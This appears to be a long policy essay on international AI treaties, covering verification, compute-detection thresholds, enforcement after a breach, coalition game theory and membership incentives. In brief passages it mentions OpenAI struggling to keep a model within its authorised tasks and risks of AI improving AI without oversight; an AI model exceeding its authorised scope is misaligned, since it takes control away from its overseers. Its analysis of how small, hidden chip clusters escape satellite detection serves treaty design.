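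A right to inspect is worth little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. No government has ever demanded one. Governments may worry about the diplomatic damage from a wrong accusation, or about inviting a similar inspection of their own sites. An AI agreement would do better to make inspections routine, so that sending inspectors would not imply an accusation.

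Intrusive checks also expose secrets that rivals want. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes reducing the need for such checks by building AI agents that obey their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Like separate ballast tanks, this would prevent some breaches instead of catching them later. But each government would still need proof that its rival was using those agents and had no others. Scher and Thiergart think the approach is probably feasible for 2024's AI systems after a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. OpenAI's recent trouble keeping a model within its authorised tasks suggests that this is already difficult.

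### The breaking point

All these checks become harder as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a control's "enforcement breaking point" as the level of compute at which it stops working. The paper divides enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips inside monitored data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. The first two can still work when a violation needs only a small cluster, though both become more expensive. Finding hidden chips stops working much sooner.

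A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building, so satellites can usually spot it. With 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and with 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container. In a small test sample, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

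Records of chip sales help, but they leave some chips untraced. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and had located the data centres holding about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably scattered among small owners. If one government had gathered them all, and each was as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

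The compute needed for a given capability has been falling quickly. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose it falls sixfold a year and that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. After two years it takes 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24. The next table uses the same chip speed as before and shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish the run in 90 days:

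| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

On these assumptions, it takes about eight months for the cluster to shrink below 10,000 chips, the size at which satellites begin to miss it. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, this takes thirteen months, and if it falls sixtyfold, a little over three. A developer willing to spend about ten months on the original run could already complete it with 10,000 chips. The compute accounting in the earlier example fails too. The 44 million chip-hours that inspectors couldn't explain were too few for one run of 10^26 FLOP, but after two years they would be enough for more than twenty runs that reach the same capability.

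The number of places to search also grows as the relevant data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about 100 H100s. The likely cheats at the larger size are governments and very big companies. Universities, start-ups and criminal groups could also break the agreement at the smaller size, and most of them aren't parties to it.

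Proposed limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Satellites can't find clusters that small, so the draft depends on owners declaring the chips they already have and on tracking new chips from the factory, which is practical while only a handful of companies make them.

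Governments could slow the fall in required compute by restricting research as well as chips, but small experiments are almost impossible to police. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Researchers usually need bigger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and inspectors would have a better chance of detecting those.

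Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 90-day cluster in the example would stay above 10,000 chips for six and a half years instead of eight months. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the researchers who continued could pick the most promising ideas. AI systems could also do the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

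Finding a breach late is much worse in AI than in shipping, because an owner can still fit tanks to an offending ship, but nobody can prove that every copy of a trained model has been deleted. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A penalty imposed after the training run can't undo the breach, though it may still deter the next developer.

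### After detection

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how governments should respond once inspectors find a violation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds few concrete proposals for enforcement that would change what the major powers do. It suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline because governments know them from other disputes.

The American strategist Fred Iklé saw the same gap at the start of the 1960s, when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would not deter a country from cheating unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He returned to the problem the next year in "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts his doubts about the usual answers. Iklé thought world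 opinion was weak because "memory is so short", and that the injured country might put other policies ahead of responding to a breach it could no longer prevent.

The history of the Washington Naval Treaty supports his view. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

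Governments also have to agree that a breach took place. Roberts recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that states with no stake in a violation seldom help to punish it, and that some dispute the evidence because this is easier than acting on it. Evidence about a secret training run would probably come from spies or a company insider, and an accuser might have to reveal its source. The run could be over before other governments were persuaded.

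If one government trains a forbidden model, the simplest response is for the other to train one too. A government that has kept its chips and staff can start within days, although it needs months to finish. The threat to respond this way is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that is already racing, whichever game the two are playing.

Iklé called steps of this kind restorative and doubted that they would deter anyone, because a cheat that escaped detection would come out ahead and one that got caught would only return to the situation before the agreement ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). His view is too pessimistic if the cheat valued the agreement. In the earlier game of two rivals, the cheat's payoff falls from 3 to 1 once the other side resumes racing. But the cheat keeps whatever lead it gained before anyone noticed. Matching also hurts the punisher, which has to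 build the technology it wanted both sides to leave alone.

Iklé thought injured countries would have to do more than restore the balance and make a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and accepting sharper competition than before. The equivalent in AI would be outspending the cheat on a crash programme, with less time for testing. A government that feared the technology enough to sign the agreement would be reluctant to do this, and its rival would know that.

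Withdrawing from a treaty is easy, but it frees the cheat as well as the victim from its limits, as the end of the INF Treaty freed Russia. It also takes time if the treaty requires notice. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A member would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build. That is shorter than the notice period in roughly seven out of ten of the 86 agreements in one comparison, but long enough for a developer to do much of a large training run.

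A milder response would suspend only the limit the rival broke and keep the inspectors in place. The injured government could then match the breach and still see what the rival did next. Restoring the suspended limit would also be easier than negotiating a new treaty.

Finke expects that the great powers would have few material reasons to comply, and that concern for their reputation would be their main motive for complying. That concern may weaken as AI improves. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable to a country that needs to trade, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with countries that lack it.

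Broad trade sanctions between the United States and China would hurt both economies and take months or years to have much effect. Iklé expected sanctions to restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones. Restricting chips is more precise, but it also works slowly, and so would a cut-off by Taiwan. The United States has largely used up this threat against China. It tightened its controls again in November 2026 for reasons unrelated to any agreement, so China would lose less if Washington restricted chips to punish cheating. Washington could instead relax the controls while China complied and tighten them again after a breach. That would restore the threat, but only if the relief was worth having and Congress didn't block it.

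*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a faster method, in which AI chips need a licence to keep working and violators lose theirs. If the licences expired every month, an offender's chips would stop within weeks without anyone seizing them. This is the closest equivalent to detaining a tanker, since it puts little burden on the punisher and lasts until the owner complies. It would probably work against a company, or against a country that imports its chips. A superpower is unlikely to let a rival shut off computers that its banks and armed forces use. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would reduce the risk of abuse but also slow the response.

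A government can punish its own developers much more easily than a rival government can. It can withdraw a licence, cut off the electricity or prosecute the managers, all within days. It can also impose penalties far larger than the $1 million fines in California's law. Shutting down all of OpenAI's computing power would waste $137 million of capacity a day, or $10 billion in 73 days, not counting lost customers. Prison sentences would affect individual engineers, who stand to gain much less from a secret project than their company does.

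These threats are credible if the company has deceived its government, but much less so if the government ordered or quietly welcomed the breach. Even an honest government may hesitate to close a company that supplies its army and a large part of its economy. Barnett lists AI companies' political influence and society's dependence on their products among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A regulator that had already stopped one profitable training run could more credibly threaten to stop another.

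Force is the fastest penalty and the most dangerous. The draft treaty of 2025 provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes once diplomacy has failed. The drafters say force must be available as a last resort to deter governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. They accept that an agreement could leave this threat implicit, but they think stating it makes the deterrent more effective, and that spelling out when force is acceptable may help prevent abuse. A strike could destroy a data centre in hours, but not a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

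Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so the threat of force is credible against a state without nuclear weapons. Attacking the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so the attacker would have to believe that doing nothing was at least as dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that a government might believe this if it expected a rival that alone had powerful AI to gain a lasting advantage in every kind of power, perhaps even over nuclear deterrence, and to use it to destroy other states. A threat that is credible only when a government is that frightened is dangerous to rely on, because the same fear could lead it to strike over a false alarm. *Against racing to AGI* finds it unclear whether deterrence would on balance raise or lower the risk from AI systems that don't do what their developers intend.

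### When a warning is enough

Governments may not need a severe penalty for cheating if each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The Carter administration defended SALT II similarly. According to a Heritage Foundation paper, it conceded that the Soviet Union might get away with some cheating, but said the United States would have time to discover and respond to any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. By that reasoning, verification doesn't have to catch every violation. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, asked how large an evasion would have to be to matter militarily.

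For AI, a warning is enough if a rival can detect a breach and respond before the cheater gains an advantage the rival can't counter. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cheater needs six months, foreign intelligence notices after two, and the rival needs three more to catch up. Cheating would then bring no lasting advantage, and neither government would have to be willing to impose sanctions or drop bombs. Each would only have to stay ready to respond by keeping its chips, its staff and some unfinished plans.

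The margin in that example is one month, and progress in AI would tend to reduce it. If better methods shortened the forbidden project from six months to three, the rival would still need five months to notice and catch up. AI might help the rival build faster too, but ministers would still have to read the intelligence, argue about it and persuade their allies. And if a small lead can widen on its own, which *Demonstrating Restraint* describes as possible, a rival that starts a month late might never catch up.

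Early warning is also less useful if both sides fear losing control of the technology. A country can deter a rival's missiles by building its own, but a second uncontrollable AI system wouldn't protect anyone from the first. The injured government could use the time to persuade or force the other to stop, but racing to catch up would increase the danger. If only one side fears losing control, the other may treat the warning as a reason to hurry.

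Cheating below the breaking point may never trigger a warning. Even two governments that wanted restraint and trusted each other completely would still be vulnerable to anyone able to hide a thousand chips.

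## Who must be a member, and what would make them join?

An AI agreement fails if a party outside it can do what it forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement therefore needs at least the United States and China, and it needs more members the longer it has to last.

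Every government is free to stay out, though, and may do better by carrying on while others hold back. Economists call this free riding.

### How large a group can hold together

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, an agreement they have to enforce themselves can achieve little more than they would without one. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, explains the problem with a simple game in which a party that holds back gives something up, but every party benefits, including those that don't hold back.

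Suppose that each party that holds back gives up 2.5 and gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 1. A party that holds back alone has a net loss of 1.5. If two hold back, each receives 2 and gives up 2.5, a net loss of 0.5. If three do, each has a net gain of 0.5. Three is therefore the smallest group for which restraint is worthwhile. In general, the minimum group size is the smallest whole number greater than the amount a party gives up divided by the benefit it gives each party.

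A group of three is also stable. If one member left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. A larger group isn't stable, as the payoffs show when twenty parties matter:

| Members holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 17.5 | No outsiders |

In a group of four, each member gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other three still gain by holding back, so the one that left gets 3 without holding back itself.

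If only three parties matter, the stable group includes all of them. If twenty matter, the stable group still has only three members, who gain 0.5 each, while the seventeen outsiders gain 3 each. The total gain is 52.5, which is 15% of the 350 that all twenty could have gained by holding back together.

A larger group can hold together if restraint costs nearly as much as it is worth. At a cost of 19.5 instead of 2.5, restraint is worthwhile only if all twenty take part, so any member who leaves ends the agreement. But each member then gains only 0.5, for a total of 10. This is why Barrett expects self-enforcing agreements to be small, or large but with little effect.

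Threats don't solve the problem. If twenty members threatened to end the agreement for good should anyone leave, and everyone believed them, nobody would leave. But once one had left, the other nineteen could still get 16.5 each by holding back and would get nothing by carrying out the threat, so they would probably forgive the departure. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the members that have to carry it out can't do better by agreeing to drop it. In this example, no group larger than three can make this threat credible.

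Barrett's model also bears on the dispute between the managerial and enforcement schools. He assumes that states obey every treaty they join, as Chayes and Chayes would hope, and still finds that few will join when cooperation would help most. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat that keeps members from leaving will also keep them from cheating. Barrett therefore thinks free riding limits cooperation more than cheating does. But this reasoning only holds if states can see what the others are doing. A government that openly leaves an AI agreement can expect its rivals to respond, while one that cheats in secret keeps the benefit of their restraint, so the agreement has to deter secret cheating as well as leaving.

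The result is less gloomy if members expect one departure to lead to others. In a group of six whose members can't return once they leave, each member gets 3.5. If one left, the other five would get 2.5 each. More would then leave until only three remained, because an outsider to a group of three gets 3. The first to leave would also end up with 3 instead of 3.5, so it does better to stay. By the same reasoning, groups of 9, 12, 15 and 18 can also hold together.

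If either the United States or China withdrew from an AI agreement, the other would almost certainly stop restraining itself, so each has good reason to expect that if it left, others would leave too. A small country would have less reason to worry about this, because it could leave without much effect on the other members.

### Does AI have three parties or twenty?

A limit on the largest training runs is closer to the case with three parties. The United States and China have about 82% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, and each government can make rules for its own companies. In Barrett's model, two sufficiently patient parties can always sustain full cooperation, so the number of parties can't explain why Washington and Beijing haven't agreed to a limit.

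It could become a problem later. As compute requirements fall, a limit set at a fixed level of danger could go from involving three parties to involving twenty within a few years.

Barrett's model assumes that all parties are alike, but the parties to an AI agreement would not be. If the United States stayed out, restraint by seventeen other countries would achieve very little. The model also leaves out rivalry. A country outside a climate treaty enjoys cleaner air that the members paid for, but a country outside an AI agreement might also take the lead in AI and use it against the members.

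Suppose that each member also loses 0.5 for every capable party that keeps racing. With twenty parties, a group of three no longer gains, because each member loses 8.5 to the seventeen outsiders. Members gain from restraint only once nine parties have joined. Each then gets 9 in benefits, gives up 2.5 by not racing, and loses 5.5 to the eleven outsiders, for a net gain of 1. With eight members, each would have a net loss of 0.5.

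Fear of losing the lead therefore makes a small agreement harder to start, but it also requires a successful one to be larger. If only three parties matter, the stable group still includes all three. A member could still be tempted to leave if it expected to gain a lasting lead before the others noticed and resumed racing.

### Few members or many?

Reluctant members may weaken an agreement's terms, so Downs and colleagues suggest admitting only states that won't often need to break the rules. Those states may then be able to set and enforce a standard strict enough to make up for what the excluded states would have contributed. This could explain why many deep agreements have few members, but Downs and colleagues said in 1996 that they did not know whether the trade-off was real.

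Two years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that an agreement could avoid much of the trade-off by admitting members in stages. Suppose members vote on a single pollution limit for everyone, and the state with the middle preference gets its way. If eleven states all join at the start, the sixth greenest decides, but if only the five greenest join, the third greenest decides and the limit is stricter. Other states can join later, as they become willing to accept stricter terms. Downs and colleagues tested the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

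Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must follow the same policy. If states can negotiate different duties, a reluctant member can promise less without weakening anyone else's promise, and excluding it would only lose what it was willing to do. GATT's founders invited states widely and admitted India, which was among the most protectionist in the world. When the Montreal Protocol on ozone took effect, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it controlled. Each member was allowed a different level of consumption.

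The evidence is mixed on whether there is a trade-off between an agreement's depth and the number of its members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of GATT and the WTO, notes that one could emerge as an agreement grows even if there was none at the start. Both organisations increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more countries joined. Among regional economic organisations, however, the number of members has no clear relationship with depth. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the question is too simple, because depth has several dimensions, including how specific a treaty is.

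An AI agreement could fit either theory. If all members shared a single cap on training compute, one government that insisted on a higher cap would raise it for all. Inspection and reporting rules could vary more easily from country to country. The United States might accept permanent inspectors at its largest data centres, while a country with one small site sent a yearly report.

Unequal duties can cause resentment, as when Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty partly because it wanted the same limits as Britain and the United States. When duties are unequal, the strongest members can also give themselves the lightest ones, as the nuclear powers did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

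Excluding reluctant states makes sense only if the agreement can work without them. An AI treaty without China might have stricter terms, but the United States would soon doubt whether it could safely keep to them. Staged membership is more useful for countries behind the United States and China in AI, which could join after those two had settled the terms.

### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to discourage free riding. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later also products that contained them. Outsiders lost customers, and manufacturers had less reason to move their factories to countries without limits. From the early 1990s, rich members also helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases, which had no penalty for staying out. The United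 States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it found its target too costly.

Members also had their own reasons to enforce the Montreal trade ban, since it protected their companies from competitors that ignored the rules. This made their threat to enforce it more believable than one that would have hurt members as much as outsiders.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out the most harmful chemicals. But Barrett argues that the agreement added little for rich countries, because the benefits of a ban so outweighed its costs that each of them would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty's harder task was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to places without a ban.

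Some of the history suggests that the Montreal Protocol changed what its members did. The European Community resisted large cuts during the talks, and the first version required members only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to end it. How much credit the treaty deserves depends on what rich countries would have done alone as the evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew. Even if it deserves a lot, its trade ban mostly had to persuade smaller producers to follow governments that already wanted a limit, whereas in AI the governments with the most to limit are the reluctant ones.

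In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs", whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. He tested the idea in a model of fifteen regions, with tariffs of up to 10%. A tariff of a few percent brought most regions into a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff left many outside. As in the model of Downs and colleagues, a deeper agreement needed a heavier penalty.

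A similar tariff would do little to bring a leading AI power into an agreement. Suppose a country's exports are worth a fifth of its national income, and club members buy all of them. If its exporters absorbed all of a 3% tariff, the country would lose 0.6% of its income. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would accept a much larger loss to stay in the race. It could also retaliate with tariffs. The same penalty might still persuade a smaller country that sold most of its exports to club members and had little chance of leading in AI.

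### Waiting for the others

A government may be willing to hold back only if others do so at the same time. A treaty can reduce the risk of going first by taking effect only after enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from members that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

The same formula would work badly for AI. The United States alone has 72% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count, so it could meet the requirement with ten countries that had no frontier developers. Raising the threshold to 80% wouldn't require China to join, because the countries other than China together have about 90%. A threshold above that share would require China, but a few mid-sized owners of chips could then block the treaty too. It would be simpler to name the states whose ratification is essential.

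The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of requiring too many states to join. It can take effect only after 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear power plants or research reactors, have ratified it. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. After thirty years the treaty is still not in force, so its members can't use the on-site inspections it provides for.

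The treaty has still had some effect. Its supporters built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea announced a nuclear test. But its rules let any one of the 44 states block the agreement, including the states most likely to want to.

A strict rule may also fail to deter free riding because the other parties can abandon it. In the earlier example with twenty parties, a rule that all must ratify would give each party 17.5 if all did and nothing if one refused. But the other nineteen could then drop the rule and still get 16.5 each, while the one that refused would get 19 without holding back. A threat to give up the agreement is believable only if the missing party is essential, as the United States or China would be to a limit on the largest training runs.

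Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than they need to take effect. He suggests that minimum-membership rules usually help states coordinate rather than stop them from free riding. That would still be useful in AI, since neither leading government would have to restrain itself before the other ratified.

### A penalty large enough, but not too large

A heavier penalty gives an agreement's members more reason to obey, but it may also discourage others from joining, because an inspector's mistake could lead to an honest developer being punished. A simple model posted on an online forum in 2026 quantifies this tradeoff. Its author says they have no formal training in computer science or game theory and used AI to check the calculations, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

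A developer can stay out, join and obey, or join and cheat. Staying out is worth zero. In the illustrative case, membership is worth 0.48 and obeying the rules costs 0.20, in units that could be billions of euros. A cheat avoids that cost and gains another 0.35, but spends 0.10 hiding the breach. The chance of a penalty is 50% for a cheat and 6% for an honest member.

Call the penalty F. A cheat expects to lose 0.50F and an honest member 0.06F, so the penalty makes cheating less attractive by the difference, 0.44F. That has to exceed the net advantage of cheating:

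0.44F > 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10, so F > 1.02

Honest membership must also be worth more than staying out:

0.48 − 0.20 − 0.06F > 0, so F < 4.67

Any penalty between 1.02 and 4.67 therefore makes a developer willing to join and obey. If the penalty were lower, the developer would join and cheat. An honest developer would stay out if it were higher, for fear of a false accusation.

Better inspections widen the range of workable penalties. If inspectors halved the rate of false penalties to 3%, the upper limit would rise to 9.33. If their chance of catching a cheat fell below about 16%, no penalty would work, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest developers out. The same would happen if the extra gain from cheating rose above about 1.95, which it might easily do in a race where one secret training run could bring a large lead.

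In the model, membership also becomes more valuable as coverage grows. The figure of 0.48 is for an agreement that covers 60% of frontier capacity. At 25% coverage, membership would be worth only 0.20, which is no more than what a member loses by obeying. Early members may therefore need a promise that the rules won't apply until enough others join.

Its weakest assumption is that staying out is always worth zero. In Barrett's model, outsiders benefit from the members' restraint, and benefit more as more parties join. If staying out were worth 0.20 in the forum example, the largest penalty the developer would accept would fall from 4.67 to 1.33. At 0.22, no penalty would be low enough for the developer to join and still high enough to deter it from cheating.

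The model is more useful for designing a licence for companies than for designing a treaty between superpowers. A government can fine a developer or close its data centre, but no treaty body could force the United States or China to pay a fine.

### Three plans for membership

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted the 2025 treaty. They would start with the United States and China and then seek nearly universal membership. In a reply to critics who fear that other countries would carry on, MIRI lists ways that non-member countries could weaken the agreement. Researchers could move there, members could secretly send work there, and companies there could undercut those that had to pay for safety. Members would also have to spend more on monitoring these countries.

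MIRI proposes offering countries that join access to shared computing clusters, technical help and support with the costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of AI services from these countries. MIRI expects most countries with many chips to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. It cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions on North Korea as precedents for dealing with holdouts, although North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

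The plan leaves open how much power the leaders would share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with an executive council of two members, the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of fifteen. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects the other ten. A majority can order a short-notice inspection, so the council could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site even if both governments objected. The smaller council would be easier for the two leaders to accept, but other countries might be reluctant to join an agreement they had no power to change.

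Belfield would start with the United States and its allies. His Secure Chips Agreement would make imports of advanced chips depend on certified regulation. Under the agreement, an international agency built from the existing network of government AI safety institutes would check compliance and share the benefits of AI. In his separate plan for a joint AI project among allies, agreements with adversaries come last.

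Starting with allies is easier, but it leaves out China, one of the two parties that matter most. Because the United States already denies China its best chips, an offer to sell them could do more to persuade China to join than a threat to withhold them. But American officials would then have to trust the agreement enough to sell a rival the computing power they had spent years denying it.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme for civilian AI that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. An international body would check whether a country's rules met a common standard. Members would then refuse to sell specialised hardware to uncertified countries or to import goods made with those countries' AI. One advantage is that each government would regulate its own companies. But customs officers would struggle to tell whether a car or a medicine was designed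 with a model from an uncertified country, especially if nearly every manufacturer used AI.

| Plan | First members | Reward for joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | United States and China | Shared computing, technical help and lower costs | No AI chips; sanctions and possible sabotage |
| Belfield | United States and its allies | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | No advanced chips |
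| Trager and colleagues | States that meet the standard | Access to members' markets and hardware | Bans on AI-made exports and hardware imports |

All three plans rely on access to chips or markets to attract members. That access is a strong inducement for a country that wants to use AI but can't make its own hardware. It is a weak one for the United States, because American companies already design most of the chips and run most of the data centres. China might value the chips more, but it would have to weigh them against inspections and the risk that Washington would cut off supplies again.

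### Would the two leaders join?

McBride and Thierer oppose any binding limit on the United States because they fear other countries would overtake it, and they see its lead in AI as a large part of its national security. They also worry that an international limit on what models can do would restrict speech protected by the US Constitution. They note that China declined to sign even a non-binding document on the responsible military use of AI, and they take this as a sign that it wouldn't cooperate either.

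The two governments' positions in 2026 give this argument some support. Trump rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen. Xi has been friendlier to the idea, and in July he called for a global system of AI governance. But China risks little by calling for such a system while the United States refuses to discuss it, and Beijing hasn't publicly offered to admit inspectors to its leading laboratories.

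The danger of being overtaken is a good reason not to hold back alone, but a weaker reason to reject a treaty that takes effect only after both governments ratify it and lets either respond if the other cheats. Under such a treaty, each government would hold back in exchange for the other doing the same. This argument depends on detecting a breach in time, so it would be much less convincing for research that needs only a few hundred chips.

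Chatham House's objection that Washington can already regulate its own companies also doesn't account for Chinese developers, whom American law can't stop from training a dangerous model. If US officials thought such a model could cause a catastrophe wherever it was built, Chinese restraint would be worth making concessions for. If they thought the main danger was losing the race, they would have little reason to accept a limit on the country in the lead.

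MIRI expects governments to become more willing to join as they learn more about the risks, though it admits in its draft that the political will doesn't exist yet. Governments have changed their minds about weapons before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1980s, but that history can't show whether they will do the same with AI, or do it soon enough.

If both leaders wanted an agreement, they would have most of the tools needed to bring in other countries. Together with their allies, they control nearly all production of advanced chips, and few states could afford to lose trade with both. Nobody else could put comparable pressure on the two leaders. The longer they wait, the more other parties they will need, because compute requirements are falling.

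## How much should a first agreement demand?

If Washington and Beijing negotiated over frontier AI, their first agreement could require anything from reporting accidents to halting frontier training. A lighter requirement would be easier to sign and enforce, but it might not change any developer's plans.

### Six commitments, from reports to a halt

The table ranks six possible commitments by how much each would change a leading developer's present course. The ranking relies on judgement because developers rarely publish their plans.

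| Commitment | What a leading developer would have to change | Who would give up most |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Tell a rival government about some accidents | A developer with an accident that nobody else has noticed |
| Shared tests | Wait some weeks before each release | Developers that publish their weights |
| Outside audits | Show unreleased models and internal records to outsiders | Chinese developers; in America, Meta and SpaceXAI |
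| Limits on AI improving AI without human oversight | Slow down or restaff its own research | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Cap on capability growth | Delay or shrink its next models | The leader or the followers, depending on the kind of cap |
| Halt | Cancel its next models | American developers in revenue, Chinese developers in lost chances to catch up |

American developers already give their government up to 30 days with a new model before release, so a shared test would hardly delay them. The test would be a bigger change for developers that publish their weights, as Chinese developers often do, because they can't withdraw a published model that later fails. Audits would also change little at Anthropic, which already allows embedded evaluators, or at OpenAI, which has said it will.

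A limit on AI improving AI would go further. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The limit's effect would depend heavily on its wording. People still direct the research, so a ban on fully automated research would change nothing today. Amodei has suggested a rule that would have an effect now, under which a developer would wait some number of days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable AI. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists new internal Anthropic models in August, September and November. If training finished in those months, a 30-day wait would have kept the newest model out of Anthropic's research for roughly two-thirds of the time between August and November.

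A cap at a fixed level of capability would stop the leader first and let the developers behind it catch up. Since China trails by four to eight months, a cap that lasted a year could erase the American lead. A limit on the rate of improvement would preserve that lead by allowing every developer to improve by the same amount each month.

A halt would also keep the current leaders ahead. In June Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and an analyst quoted by 龙 took this to mean that everyone else should stop and let Anthropic lead. Amodei rejects a halt, but 机器之心 reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is between a sixth and a third of the American lead over China.

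### Counting calculations

Which developers a limit restricts depends on the unit it uses. Most laws and proposals use training compute, which a developer knows before a run starts and inspectors can check by counting chips. California and New York both set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that relied on that threshold alone would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan thinks a developer that did not limit the speed of its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run. A cap at that level would then demand little of Anthropic but a lot of a rival that needed more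 compute to get the same result.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

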